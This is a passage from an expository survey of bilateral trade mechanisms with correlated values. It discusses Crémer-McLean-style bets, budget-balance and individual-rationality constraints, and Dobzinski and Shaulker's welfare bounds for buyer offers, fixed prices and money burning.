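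Accounts also differ on whether trade is fully efficient. McAfee and Reny (1992) state that the bargaining problem has an efficient solution, and the ε in their other result measures how much rent the traders keep, not how many sales fail. Garratt and Pycia correctly credit them with efficient bargaining in a 2014 draft, but write in the 2015 version that outcomes get "as close to efficiency as desired".

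Kosmopoulou (2001), in *Dependence in Private Values and Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, extends the result from the seller receiving all the gains to any division of them, and notes that one trader cannot take the full surplus if individual rationality must hold ex post. If the seller took it all, the buyer would expect zero and, because they can never lose, would get zero in every outcome. They would therefore pay their full value whenever they bought, and a high-value buyer would gain by claiming a lower value.

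### One trader's bet is the other trader's income

A mediator who runs these bets must be able to cover large payouts. In the four-case sale with ρ = 0.01, the mediator pays out $235 about half the time and collects $480 about a quarter of the time. How efficient can trade be if there is no mediator and the seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays?

The seller then has to take the other side of the buyer's bet. Suppose the buyer wins (1 − ρ)m from the seller if the reported ranks match and loses (1 + ρ)m to the seller if they differ. Every honest type of either trader breaks even on average. A lie by either trader makes a match less likely, so on average a buyer who lies loses 2ρm and a seller who lies gains 2ρm.

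The bet can therefore move the temptation to lie from one trader to the other but cannot reduce the total, and no other exactly balanced payment does better in this sale. The limit for trade without side payments still applies: for ρ below 0.2, each reluctant sale can go ahead with probability at most

5(1 − ρ)/(6 − 10ρ),

which passes smoothly through Myerson's 5/6 at ρ = 0. With exact balance there is no jump, and the best achievable shares are those in the last column of the table.

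Kosenok and Severinov describe the general difficulty as an incentive to "rig the lottery", since whoever receives a trader's losses would like to make that trader's honest report look false. Their remedy is a condition called Identifiability, which requires that for any pattern of reports that does not fit the joint distribution, there is a trader and a reported type for which this trader's lies alone could not have produced the pattern. The designer can then clear that trader and make those still under suspicion pay those who have been cleared.

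If Crémer and McLean's condition and Identifiability both hold, every rule with non-negative expected gains has payments that are exactly balanced and interim individually rational, and the designer can divide those gains among the types in any way. In the published version, *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus* (2008), Kosenok and Severinov state that Identifiability is generic with at least three agents, meaning that almost every joint distribution satisfies it.

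The working paper requires that no agent have more types than there are combinations of the others' types and that, with exactly three agents, at least one have three or more types. With three agents of two types each, 88 percent of joint distributions still qualify if all are equally likely. Identifiability fails for two traders with equally many types, and Kosenok and Severinov conjecture that it also fails when the numbers differ.

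Two traders can never have balanced bets of the required kind, however many types each has. Let P be the table of joint probabilities and T the table of side payments from buyer to seller, with a row for each seller value and a column for each buyer value. Entry (i, k) of the matrix PTᵀ is the payment a seller of type i expects from reporting type k, multiplied by the probability of type i. For honest sellers to break even and lying sellers to lose, this matrix must have zeros on its diagonal and negative numbers elsewhere. The buyer's matrix, PᵀT, records payments *by* the buyer, so it must have zeros on its diagonal and positive numbers elsewhere. But the cubes of the two matrices have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The seller's condition makes this trace negative, or zero if the seller has only two types, while the buyer's makes it positive, or zero if the buyer has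 only two. Both conditions can therefore hold only if each side has two types, and in that case the buyer's losses from lying are again the seller's gains.

Some sales between two traders with correlated values can still be fully efficient, as in the three-pair example and the four-case sale with ρ of at least 0.2. Kosenok and Severinov's conditions are necessary only in the sense that, without them, efficient trade fails for *some* payoffs the agents might have.

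With more traders, the jump occurs again even under exact balance. Kosenok and Severinov consider two buyers and two sellers, each with two possible values, in a case where efficient trade is impossible when values are independent. They raise the probability that all four are eager by a small δ, lower the probability that all four are reluctant by the same δ, and leave everything else unchanged. Efficient trade then becomes possible for any nonzero δ, however small.

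### Would anyone offer or accept such bets?

McAfee and Reny did not persuade everyone that the inefficiency is only an artefact of assuming independence. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* traces one line of "severe critiques" of mechanism design as a whole to results like theirs.

Zvika Neeman's *The Relevance of Private Information in Mechanism Design* (2004) traces the problem to the assumption that a trader's beliefs reveal the trader's value. Suppose that a few $100 buyers in the four-case sale hold the same beliefs about the seller as a $20 buyer. They then also expect to break even on any bet on which the $20 buyer expects to break even. By claiming a value of $20, they can expect a profit of at least 40(1 + ρ) dollars, so an efficient mechanism must leave them at least that much, however large the bet.

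Kosenok and Severinov defend the assumption for some markets. A firm's private estimate of how much ore lies under a plot determines both what the mining rights are worth to it and what it expects its rivals to think. The assumption is reasonable for mineral rights, but it fits a house or a used car poorly, because a buyer may care about the item for reasons unrelated to what they know about the seller.

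For a fixed, finite number of types, the assumption almost always holds. Heifetz and Neeman, in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006), object that fixing this number excludes most mixtures of two joint distributions. If the permitted distributions include all mixtures, and at least one of them prevents full extraction, then almost all of them do. Chen and Xiong reply in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (2013) that the distributions that allow full extraction are still generic in the topological sense on this larger space, so there are some arbitrarily close to every other distribution. The two results use different definitions of "almost all" and do not contradict each other. Neither result establishes how often real traders' beliefs reveal their values, which a designer would need to know.

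The designer must also know the traders' beliefs. Satterthwaite and colleagues repeat Robert Wilson's criticism that beliefs are a device for modelling how people choose under uncertainty, not data that anyone could use to write the rules of a market. In the four-case sale, if the designer sets the bets for ρ = 0.01 but ρ is really 0.005, an honest reluctant trader expects to lose $1.19 and stays away. If ρ is really 0.015, the same trader expects to win $1.19 from the mediator.

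Slack in the design helps a mechanism tolerate errors in the distribution, and Chen and Xiong's proof rests on showing that Crémer and McLean's mechanisms tolerate small ones. Here the designer could raise m from about $240 to $481, pay every reluctant trader a bonus of $1.20 and charge every eager one $2.41. All worthwhile sales would then go ahead without an expected deficit for any ρ between 0.0075 and 0.0125. But this doubles the stakes, and with bets of this form no stake is large enough to cover the whole range from 0.005 to 0.015.

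The model's assumption that traders are indifferent to risk also matters when stakes are high. Suppose each trader has $10,000 and logarithmic utility, a standard description of moderate risk aversion. At ρ = 0.01, a reluctant trader would want about $2.80 to accept the bet. Each trader is reluctant half the time, so the compensation also averages about $2.80 per pair of traders, more than the $1.63 that the bets add to the expected gains. Garratt and Pycia's mechanisms for risk-averse traders avoid this problem because no trader can lose more than they own, but these mechanisms work for a different reason and do not need correlation.

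The bets bring less benefit in larger markets. Satterthwaite and colleagues extend McAfee and Reny's mechanism to m buyers and m sellers and compare it with a simple double auction. The auction loses a share of the gains from trade that shrinks like 1/m², and their calculations suggest the loss may be negligible with as few as 8 or 16 traders on each side. The extended mechanism is efficient, but on average half of the buyers fail to trade and still have to pay. The amount each of them pays does not shrink towards zero as the market grows, and the worst-case deficit grows in proportion to m.

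### Constraints that bring the second best back

If no trader can lose more than some amount L, bets lose most of their force near independence. In the four-case sale with a mediator and ρ between 0 and 0.2, reluctant sales can then go ahead with probability at most

(25(1 − ρ) + 2ρL/(1 + ρ))/(30 − 50ρ),

or 1 if this is larger. With ρ = 0.01 and L = $20, the limit is 85.2 percent, compared with 83.9 percent without any bets. For every fixed L it approaches 5/6 as ρ goes to zero, so the jump in the table depends entirely on unlimited liability. Kosenok and Severinov mention work by McLean and Postlewaite in which small payments are enough, but it requires that the other agents' reports reveal the state of the world almost exactly even if one agent lies. A single buyer and a single seller have only each other's report to go by.

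Setting L = 0 gives ex post individual rationality, and the formula reduces to the one for exact balance. Either constraint alone therefore rules out full efficiency in this sale when ρ is small.

The two constraints can have different effects. In the three-pair example, requiring exact balance loses no efficiency, and the loss appears only when the designer may not move money without a sale. A designer who faces both constraints has no outsider to absorb the bets and cannot charge a trader for a false report when no sale follows. Severinov and Song (2010), in *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule to be feasible in this case, and an algorithm that checks them and computes the rents. Some joint distributions still allow full efficiency, but a small amount of correlation no longer guarantees it, so the designer again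 has to work out how much of the gains cannot be achieved.

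## What is known for correlated values when money moves only with a trade

Dobzinski and Shaulker allow any joint distribution of the two values but require exact budget balance and ex post individual rationality, and rule out side payments and lotteries. A mechanism then specifies, for each pair of values that can occur, whether trade occurs and, if it does, a price between s and b. Fixed prices and take-it-or-leave-it offers, the mechanisms researchers study most, satisfy all these restrictions.

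Dobzinski and Shaulker score a mechanism by dividing the best possible expected welfare by the expected welfare the mechanism achieves. A ratio of 1 means that no welfare is lost, and 2 means that half is lost. To prove a limit on what any mechanism can guarantee, they look for joint distributions simple enough that they can find the best mechanism by hand, rather than describing it for every distribution.

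### L-shaped distributions

Suppose each trader has k possible values, and the seller's lowest is 0. A joint distribution is L-shaped if a sale can be worthwhile only when the seller has their lowest value or the buyer has their highest. Any other pair of values either never occurs or has s above b. In a table with a row for each buyer value and a column for each seller value, the worthwhile pairs fill the first column and the last row. The three-pair example with the 10-cent payment has this shape for k = 2. Here is a case with k = 3, where the entries are probabilities:

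| | Seller at $0 | Seller at $11.10 | Seller at $13.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer at $1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer at $1.50 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer at $19.10 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

A buyer below the top value can buy only from a $0 seller. Suppose the rule lets the $1 buyer do so, at a price of at most $1. A $1.50 buyer could then claim a value of $1 and gain at least 50 cents whenever the seller's value is $0, so they would lie if telling the truth got them no sale. So if some buyer below the top value trades with the $0 seller, every buyer between that one and the top does too. They must all pay the same price, since otherwise those charged more would claim the value with the lowest price. This argument still holds when values are correlated, because a buyer's true value may affect how likely they are to meet a $0 seller, but their report does not.

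The same is true in reverse for sellers above $0, who can sell only to the top buyer. If one of them trades, so do all those with lower values, and they all receive the same price. The two thresholds determine whether each worthwhile pair trades, except for the pair at the corner of the L, the $0 seller and the top buyer. Every feasible rule therefore consists of a threshold for the lower buyers, a threshold for the higher sellers, and a choice of whether the corner pair trades. With ten values on each side, there are 524,288 ways to choose which of the 19 worthwhile pairs trade, but only 200 of them have this form.

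### At most k pairs can trade

Many of these rules are still infeasible. Let T be the top buyer's value, β the lowest buyer value that trades with the $0 seller, σ the highest seller value that trades with the top buyer, and p the price at the corner. A $0 seller who claims σ sells only to the top buyer, for at least σ. Honesty brings them p from the top buyer and at most β from each lower buyer who trades. They are therefore honest only if

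p ≥ σ − β·Pr(β ≤ b < T | s = 0)/Pr(b = T | s = 0).

A top buyer who claims β buys only from the $0 seller, for at most β. Honesty brings them T − p from the $0 seller and at most T − σ from each higher seller who trades, so they are honest only if

p ≤ β + (T − σ)·Pr(0 < s ≤ σ | b = T)/Pr(s = 0 | b = T).

In the example with k = 3, any rule that allows the corner sale and at least three other sales fails this test:

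| Sales besides the corner | p must be at least | p must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| $0 seller with both lower buyers, top buyer with the $11.10 seller | $5.10 | $5.00 |
| $0 seller with the $1.50 buyer, top buyer with both higher sellers | $10.10 | $7.50 |
| all four | $7.10 | $7.00 |

Dobzinski and Shaulker say that an L-shaped distribution is in standard form if it has two properties. One is that the lower limit on p exceeds the upper limit for every rule that allows the corner sale and more than k sales in total. The other is that the two arms of the L match, meaning that if we number the lower buyers and the higher sellers from the bottom up, each buyer's sale adds as much to the expected gains as the same-numbered seller's. In the example, each first sale adds 50 cents and each second sale adds 37.5 cents.

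All threshold rules with the corner and k − 1 other sales produce the same gains, because the arms match and moving from one such rule to the next replaces a buyer's sale with the matching seller's sale. Rules with fewer sales produce less. Blocking the corner sale does not help either. If at least k other sales went ahead without it, the top buyer would rather claim a lower value. If fewer than k did, adding the corner sale would give a rule with at most k sales and larger gains.

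Any threshold rule with exactly k sales therefore achieves the best possible gains. Two of these rules are fixed prices. In the example, at a price of $1 the item sells whenever the seller's value is $0, and at a price of $13.10 it sells whenever the buyer's value is $19.10. So for standard L-shaped distributions, a designer who accepts all of Dobzinski and Shaulker's restrictions can simply post a price. Either price gives expected welfare of $4.775, compared with a possible $5.65, a ratio of 1.18.

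### The limits that follow

For larger k, Dobzinski and Shaulker give the lower buyers the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and choose their values so that the ith one adds

k/(2(k − 1 + i))

to the best possible expected welfare. Together the lower buyers add about (k/2)·ln 2. The top buyer is very rare, but has such a high value that this type adds about k + 2. At the fixed price that suits only the top buyer, the lower buyers never trade, and the item stays with a seller to whom it is worth nothing. The ratio is therefore about

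1 + (k/2)·ln 2/(k + 2),

which approaches 1 + (ln 2)/2, or about 1.346, as k grows. No mechanism of this kind can guarantee more than 74.3 percent of the possible welfare for all joint distributions. Coming close takes extreme values. With k = 10 the ratio is 1.28, although the top buyer already values the item at more than 6,000 times what the lowest-value buyer does.

The same method works for independent values, provided that every seller above 0 values the item more than every buyer below the top. Dobzinski and Shaulker construct independent distributions for which the best gains from trade fall short of the first best by a factor of

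1 + (H_k − 1)/(H_k + 1), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k.

This approaches 2 very slowly. It is 1.49 for k = 10 and only 1.87 for a million values on each side. No L-shaped distribution can give a limit above 2 for gains, even with correlated values. The price that suits the $0 seller and the price that suits the top buyer together cover all the worthwhile pairs, so the better of the two achieves at least half of the gains.

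For welfare with independent values, k = 2 is enough to give a limit of 1.113. The buyer's value is $1 with probability 0.57 and about $6.99 otherwise, and the seller's is $0 with probability 0.716 and about $3.65 otherwise. Full trade would need a corner price of at least $2.326 and at most $2.325. No price meets both conditions, so a mechanism without lotteries loses 10 percent of the possible welfare.

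### What a lottery changes

In an appendix, Dobzinski and Shaulker show that a lottery removes nearly all of this loss. The mediator blocks one in 1,000 of the sales between the $0 seller and the $1 buyer and sets the corner price at $2.33. The top buyer then gains slightly less by claiming $1, both traders report their values honestly, and the mechanism achieves 99.99 percent of the possible welfare.

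The same remedy works for the correlated distributions that give the limit of 1.346. In the example with k = 3, the mediator can block one in 121 of the sales between the $0 seller and the two lower buyers, who otherwise pay $1. A corner price of about $7.15 then satisfies both traders, and the higher sellers receive $13.10. This achieves 99.9 percent of the possible welfare, compared with 84.5 percent without a lottery. If the three highest values were each 10 cents lower, every pair could trade at prices of $1, $7 and $13 without a lottery.

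For every k, the two limits on p under full trade differ only by the small amount that Dobzinski and Shaulker add to the top buyer's value to make full trade infeasible. As this amount shrinks, the share of sales that a lottery must block also shrinks, and the ratio with lotteries approaches 1. The ratio of 1.346 therefore measures how much a ban on lotteries can reduce welfare, and is not a bound for mechanisms that use them. The same holds for the distributions behind the limit of 2 for gains from trade.

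Dobzinski and Shaulker's limits also apply to a designer who tosses a coin to choose between complete mechanisms, as in the random-offer mechanism. If each mechanism has no lotteries and gives traders no reason to misreport, at least one of them does as well as the average. The lotteries above instead decide individual sales, and traders who knew the outcome before reporting could sometimes gain by misreporting.

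Newer results largely supersede the deterministic limits for independent values. Bergemann and colleagues note that the one-half theorem is tight, so the limit of 2 for gains holds even with lotteries and side payments. For welfare, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) report in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that Liu, Qin and Wang have found the exact guarantee of the second best, about 88.8 percent. This is a ratio of 1.126, a stricter limit than 1.113, and it also holds when lotteries are allowed. Because independent priors are a special case of joint distributions, no mechanism can guarantee more than 88.8 percent when the values may be correlated.

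### Letting the buyer make the offer

In the buyer-offering mechanism, a buyer with value b offers the seller the price p that maximises the buyer's expected profit, (b − p)·F(p|b), where F(p|b) is the probability that the seller accepts. The seller's dominant strategy is to accept any offer above their value. Dobzinski and Shaulker prove that, for every joint distribution, this mechanism achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the possible welfare, or 63.2 percent, which is a ratio of at most e/(e − 1), about 1.582.

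The proof considers one buyer value at a time. Fix b, write F(t) for F(t|b), and let u = (b − p)·F(p) be the buyer's profit from their best offer. The mechanism loses welfare only when the seller's value lies between p and b, because the seller then refuses a worthwhile sale. Each such refusal loses b − s, so the expected loss is

∫ (F(t) − F(p)) dt = ∫ F(t) dt − u, for t from p to b.

Since p is the best offer, no other offer t can bring a profit above u, which means that F(t) ≤ u/(b − t). Nor can F(t) exceed F(b), the probability that a sale is worthwhile. The first bound is the tighter one up to t = b − u/F(b), and the second is tighter from there on. Integrating each over its own stretch gives

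∫ F(t) dt ≤ u·ln(F(b)/F(p)) + u.

The expected loss is therefore at most u·ln(F(b)/F(p)). Since u is at most b·F(p), writing z = F(p)/F(b) turns this into

loss ≤ b·F(b)·z·ln(1/z).

The expression z·ln(1/z) is at most 1/e, with equality at z = 1/e. The best possible welfare for this buyer is at least b·F(b), because the item is worth b after every worthwhile sale. So the mechanism loses at most a fraction 1/e of the possible welfare for each buyer value, and therefore also on average.

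The proof works for correlated values because it does not require comparing buyers with different beliefs. Each buyer chooses the best offer for their beliefs about the seller given b, and the bound holds for any F. The designer does not need to know the joint distribution. Sometimes no offer is exactly optimal, because the buyer's profit rises as the offer approaches a certain price but drops at that price. Restricting offers to a fine grid of prices solves this with an arbitrarily small loss.

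The bound is tight even when the buyer's value is known. Suppose b = 1 and the seller's value has distribution function F(s) = 1/(e(1 − s)) between 0 and 1 − 1/e, so that it equals 0 with probability 1/e. Every offer in this range gives the buyer the same expected profit, 1/e, so the buyer may as well offer 0 and trade only with sellers whose value is 0. A slightly higher probability of a seller at 0 would make this offer strictly best. Sales then contribute 1/e to expected welfare and unsold items contribute 1 − 2/e, for a total of 63.2 percent of the possible welfare.

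The welfare guarantee does not hold for gains. If we replace 1/e in this example with a small number δ, then F(s) = δ/(1 − s) for values up to 1 − δ. An offer of 0 then achieves gains of δ out of a possible δ + δ·ln(1/δ). At δ = 1/1,000, the mechanism achieves 13 percent of the possible gains but more than 99 percent of the welfare, because most sellers value the item almost as much as the buyer does.

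Dobzinski and Shaulker extend the mechanism to markets with several buyers and sellers of identical items. When at least two trades are worthwhile, they use McAfee's auction, which gives up the least valuable one. When only one is worthwhile, the highest-value buyer offers the lowest-value seller a price no lower than the second-highest buyer's value. The extended mechanism achieves at least half of the maximum possible welfare, again for any correlation between the values.

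### Why the seller should not make the offer

The seller-offering mechanism does not guarantee any constant fraction of the best possible welfare, even if the values are independent. Suppose the item is worth 0 to the seller, and the buyer's value is at least v with probability 1/v for every v from 1 to k. Every price v in that range earns the seller v·(1/v) = 1 on average, so k is an optimal price. If the seller asks for k, the item sells with probability 1/k, and expected welfare is 1. The best possible expected welfare is the buyer's average value, 1 + ln k, which is 7.9 for k = 1,000 and grows without limit as k increases.

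The two mechanisms differ because a buyer making the offer doesn't know the seller's value, while a seller making the offer doesn't know the buyer's. A buyer who bids too low loses at most b, which the buyer knows and takes into account. But a seller who asks too much may turn away buyers whose combined value is many times the seller's expected profit.

A designer could try to improve on both by limiting the prices that may be offered. In their 2026 paper on welfare, Dobzinski and Shaulker show that the designer can do nothing else if at least one trader must have a dominant strategy. If that trader is the seller, the mechanism is equivalent to letting the buyer choose the most profitable offer from a menu. If it is the buyer, the seller chooses from a menu of asks instead. For independent values, a well-chosen minimum offer raises the share of welfare guaranteed when the buyer makes the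 offer from 63.2 to 74.6 percent, slightly more than the 73.8 percent guaranteed by the best fixed price.

For joint distributions, no menu improves on 63.2 percent. Dobzinski and Shaulker prove this with a distribution in which the seller's value scales with the buyer's. The buyer's value b has density 1/b² between 1 and a large k, and the remaining probability is at k + 1. For each b, the ratio s/b is distributed like the seller's value in the tight example above, so the seller's value s is 0 with probability 1/e and otherwise at most 63.2 percent of b. Every doubling of b adds the same amount to the best possible welfare.

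If the buyer chooses from a menu of offers, all offers up to 63.2 percent of the buyer's value b are equally profitable, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes lower offers strictly more profitable. Every buyer then picks the lowest offer on the menu, so the mechanism is a fixed price p. Buyers with values far above p trade almost only with sellers whose value is 0, which achieves 63.2 percent of the possible welfare in those cases. Buyers with values below p do not trade, so the seller keeps the item, which is then worth only 26 percent of b on average. Buyers with values close to p do better, but their share of the total shrinks to zero as k grows. Avoiding the loss would require a minimum offer that rises with b, but the buyer would then claim a lower value.

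If the seller chooses from a menu of asks, the distribution of the buyer's value would again make all asks equally profitable for a seller at 0, but the adjustment makes higher asks more profitable. This seller therefore picks the highest ask on the menu, P. When the buyer's value is far below P, at best all sales except those with sellers at 0 go ahead, which leaves 1 − 1/e of the possible welfare. When it is far above P, almost the only sales that go ahead are those with sellers at 0, and the share is again 1 − 1/e. Choosing the best of a buyer's offer, a seller's offer and a fixed price for each distribution therefore guarantees no more than the buyer's offer alone.

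### Fixed prices and burning money

If both traders must have a dominant strategy and the budget must balance exactly, the designer can only post a fixed price or draw one at random. With correlated values, this guarantees no fixed share of the best possible welfare. Suppose the possible pairs ($s, $b) are (1, 10), (10, 100), (100, 1,000) and so on, up to a buyer's value of 10^10. Each pair has probability 1/b, and in all other cases both values are zero. Each of the ten pairs adds $1 to expected welfare if the item is sold and 10 cents if it is not. No single price allows trade in more than two of the pairs, so a fixed price achieves at most $2.80 out of $10, or 28 percent. With k pairs and a factor of k between successive values, the share falls roughly like 3/k. In Dobzinski and Shaulker's full version, every other combination of values also has a tiny probability, so honesty must be a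 dominant strategy for those combinations too.

Without those tiny probabilities, the buyer-offering mechanism would be fully efficient here, because the buyer would know the seller's value and offer exactly that. Fixed prices fail because they cannot depend on what the traders know about each other.

Babaioff and colleagues ask whether a designer can do better by burning money, that is, by charging the buyer more than the seller receives and giving the difference to neither. Consider the pairs ($1, $9) and ($10, $100). A random price suits both traders in the first pair with some probability and in the second with some probability, and the two add up to at most 1, since no price suits both pairs. Now let each pair trade with probability x, and let a $1 seller and a $100 buyer trade for certain. For honesty to be dominant, this buyer must pay $9 for the share x of the sale that they could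 also get by claiming $9, and $100 for the rest. The seller must receive $10 for the share x and $1 for the rest. The mediator avoids a deficit if

9x + 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x + (1 − x),

which holds for x up to 0.99. Both pairs can therefore trade 99 percent of the time. Without lotteries x would have to be 1, and the mediator would lose $1 whenever a $1 seller met a $100 buyer, so burning money helps only in combination with lotteries.

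When the pair is ($1, $9), however, the buyer pays $9 and the seller receives $1 for each sale, so the traders gain nothing and the mediator burns the $8 difference. Babaioff and colleagues avoid this by placing the values on a grid and making the pairs that actually occur two steps apart. The prices depend on what each trader could have got by claiming to be one step less eager, and the traders together keep more than half of the gain. For suitable joint distributions, the welfare left after subtracting the burned money is more than an eighth of the first best, while the best fixed price achieves a share as close to zero as desired. They also obtain an unbounded advantage over fixed prices in the traders' gains, even with independent values.

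Even so, a mechanism that can burn money cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the possible welfare. Babaioff and colleagues take n pairs of neighbouring values on a grid where each value is √n times the one before, with probabilities that again make all pairs equally important for welfare. In any dominant-strategy mechanism that never runs a deficit, the probabilities of trade across the n pairs add up to at most 5√n. An unsold item is worth only 1/√n as much to the seller as it would be to the buyer. The mechanism therefore achieves at most 6/√n of the possible welfare, or 10 percent for n = 3,600, even if the burned money counts as welfare.

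The two results differ because the values grow at different rates. Sales between nearby values force the mechanism to trade more often when the values are further apart, so that the mediator can cover the payments. In the successful construction, each value is about 100n times the one before, so the necessary increases are tiny and the probabilities of trade stay below 1 over the whole grid. When each value is only √n times the one before, the increases are larger, so the probabilities must start very low to stay below 1.

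### What remains open

The welfare guarantee of the best deterministic mechanism for joint distributions lies between 63.2 and 74.3 percent, and Dobzinski and Shaulker left its exact value open. Nobody appears to have narrowed this range. Babaioff and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still cite 63.2 percent as the guarantee for correlated values. The range is wider if the designer may use lotteries, because the only upper limit that then applies is the 88.8 percent from independent priors. A guarantee above 63.2 percent would have to come from a mechanism in which neither trader has a dominant strategy, because every other kind of mechanism guarantees either 63.2 percent at best or nothing.

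They also asked whether some Bayesian mechanism guarantees a constant fraction of the gains from trade when the values are correlated. Babaioff and colleagues report that Aviad Rubinstein and Kangning Wang, in an unpublished 2024 manuscript, have answered no for exactly balanced mechanisms. The answer covers mechanisms with lotteries and side payments, including those that are individually rational only at the interim stage. The one-half theorem therefore has no counterpart for correlated values under exact balance, however small the constant.

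It is still unknown whether this answer would change if the mediator could burn money, that is, keep money in some outcomes but never add any. It would not change for independent values, where weak and exact budget balance are equivalent, but that equivalence fails when the values are correlated. Crémer and McLean's bets do not settle the question, because they need a mediator who sometimes adds money.
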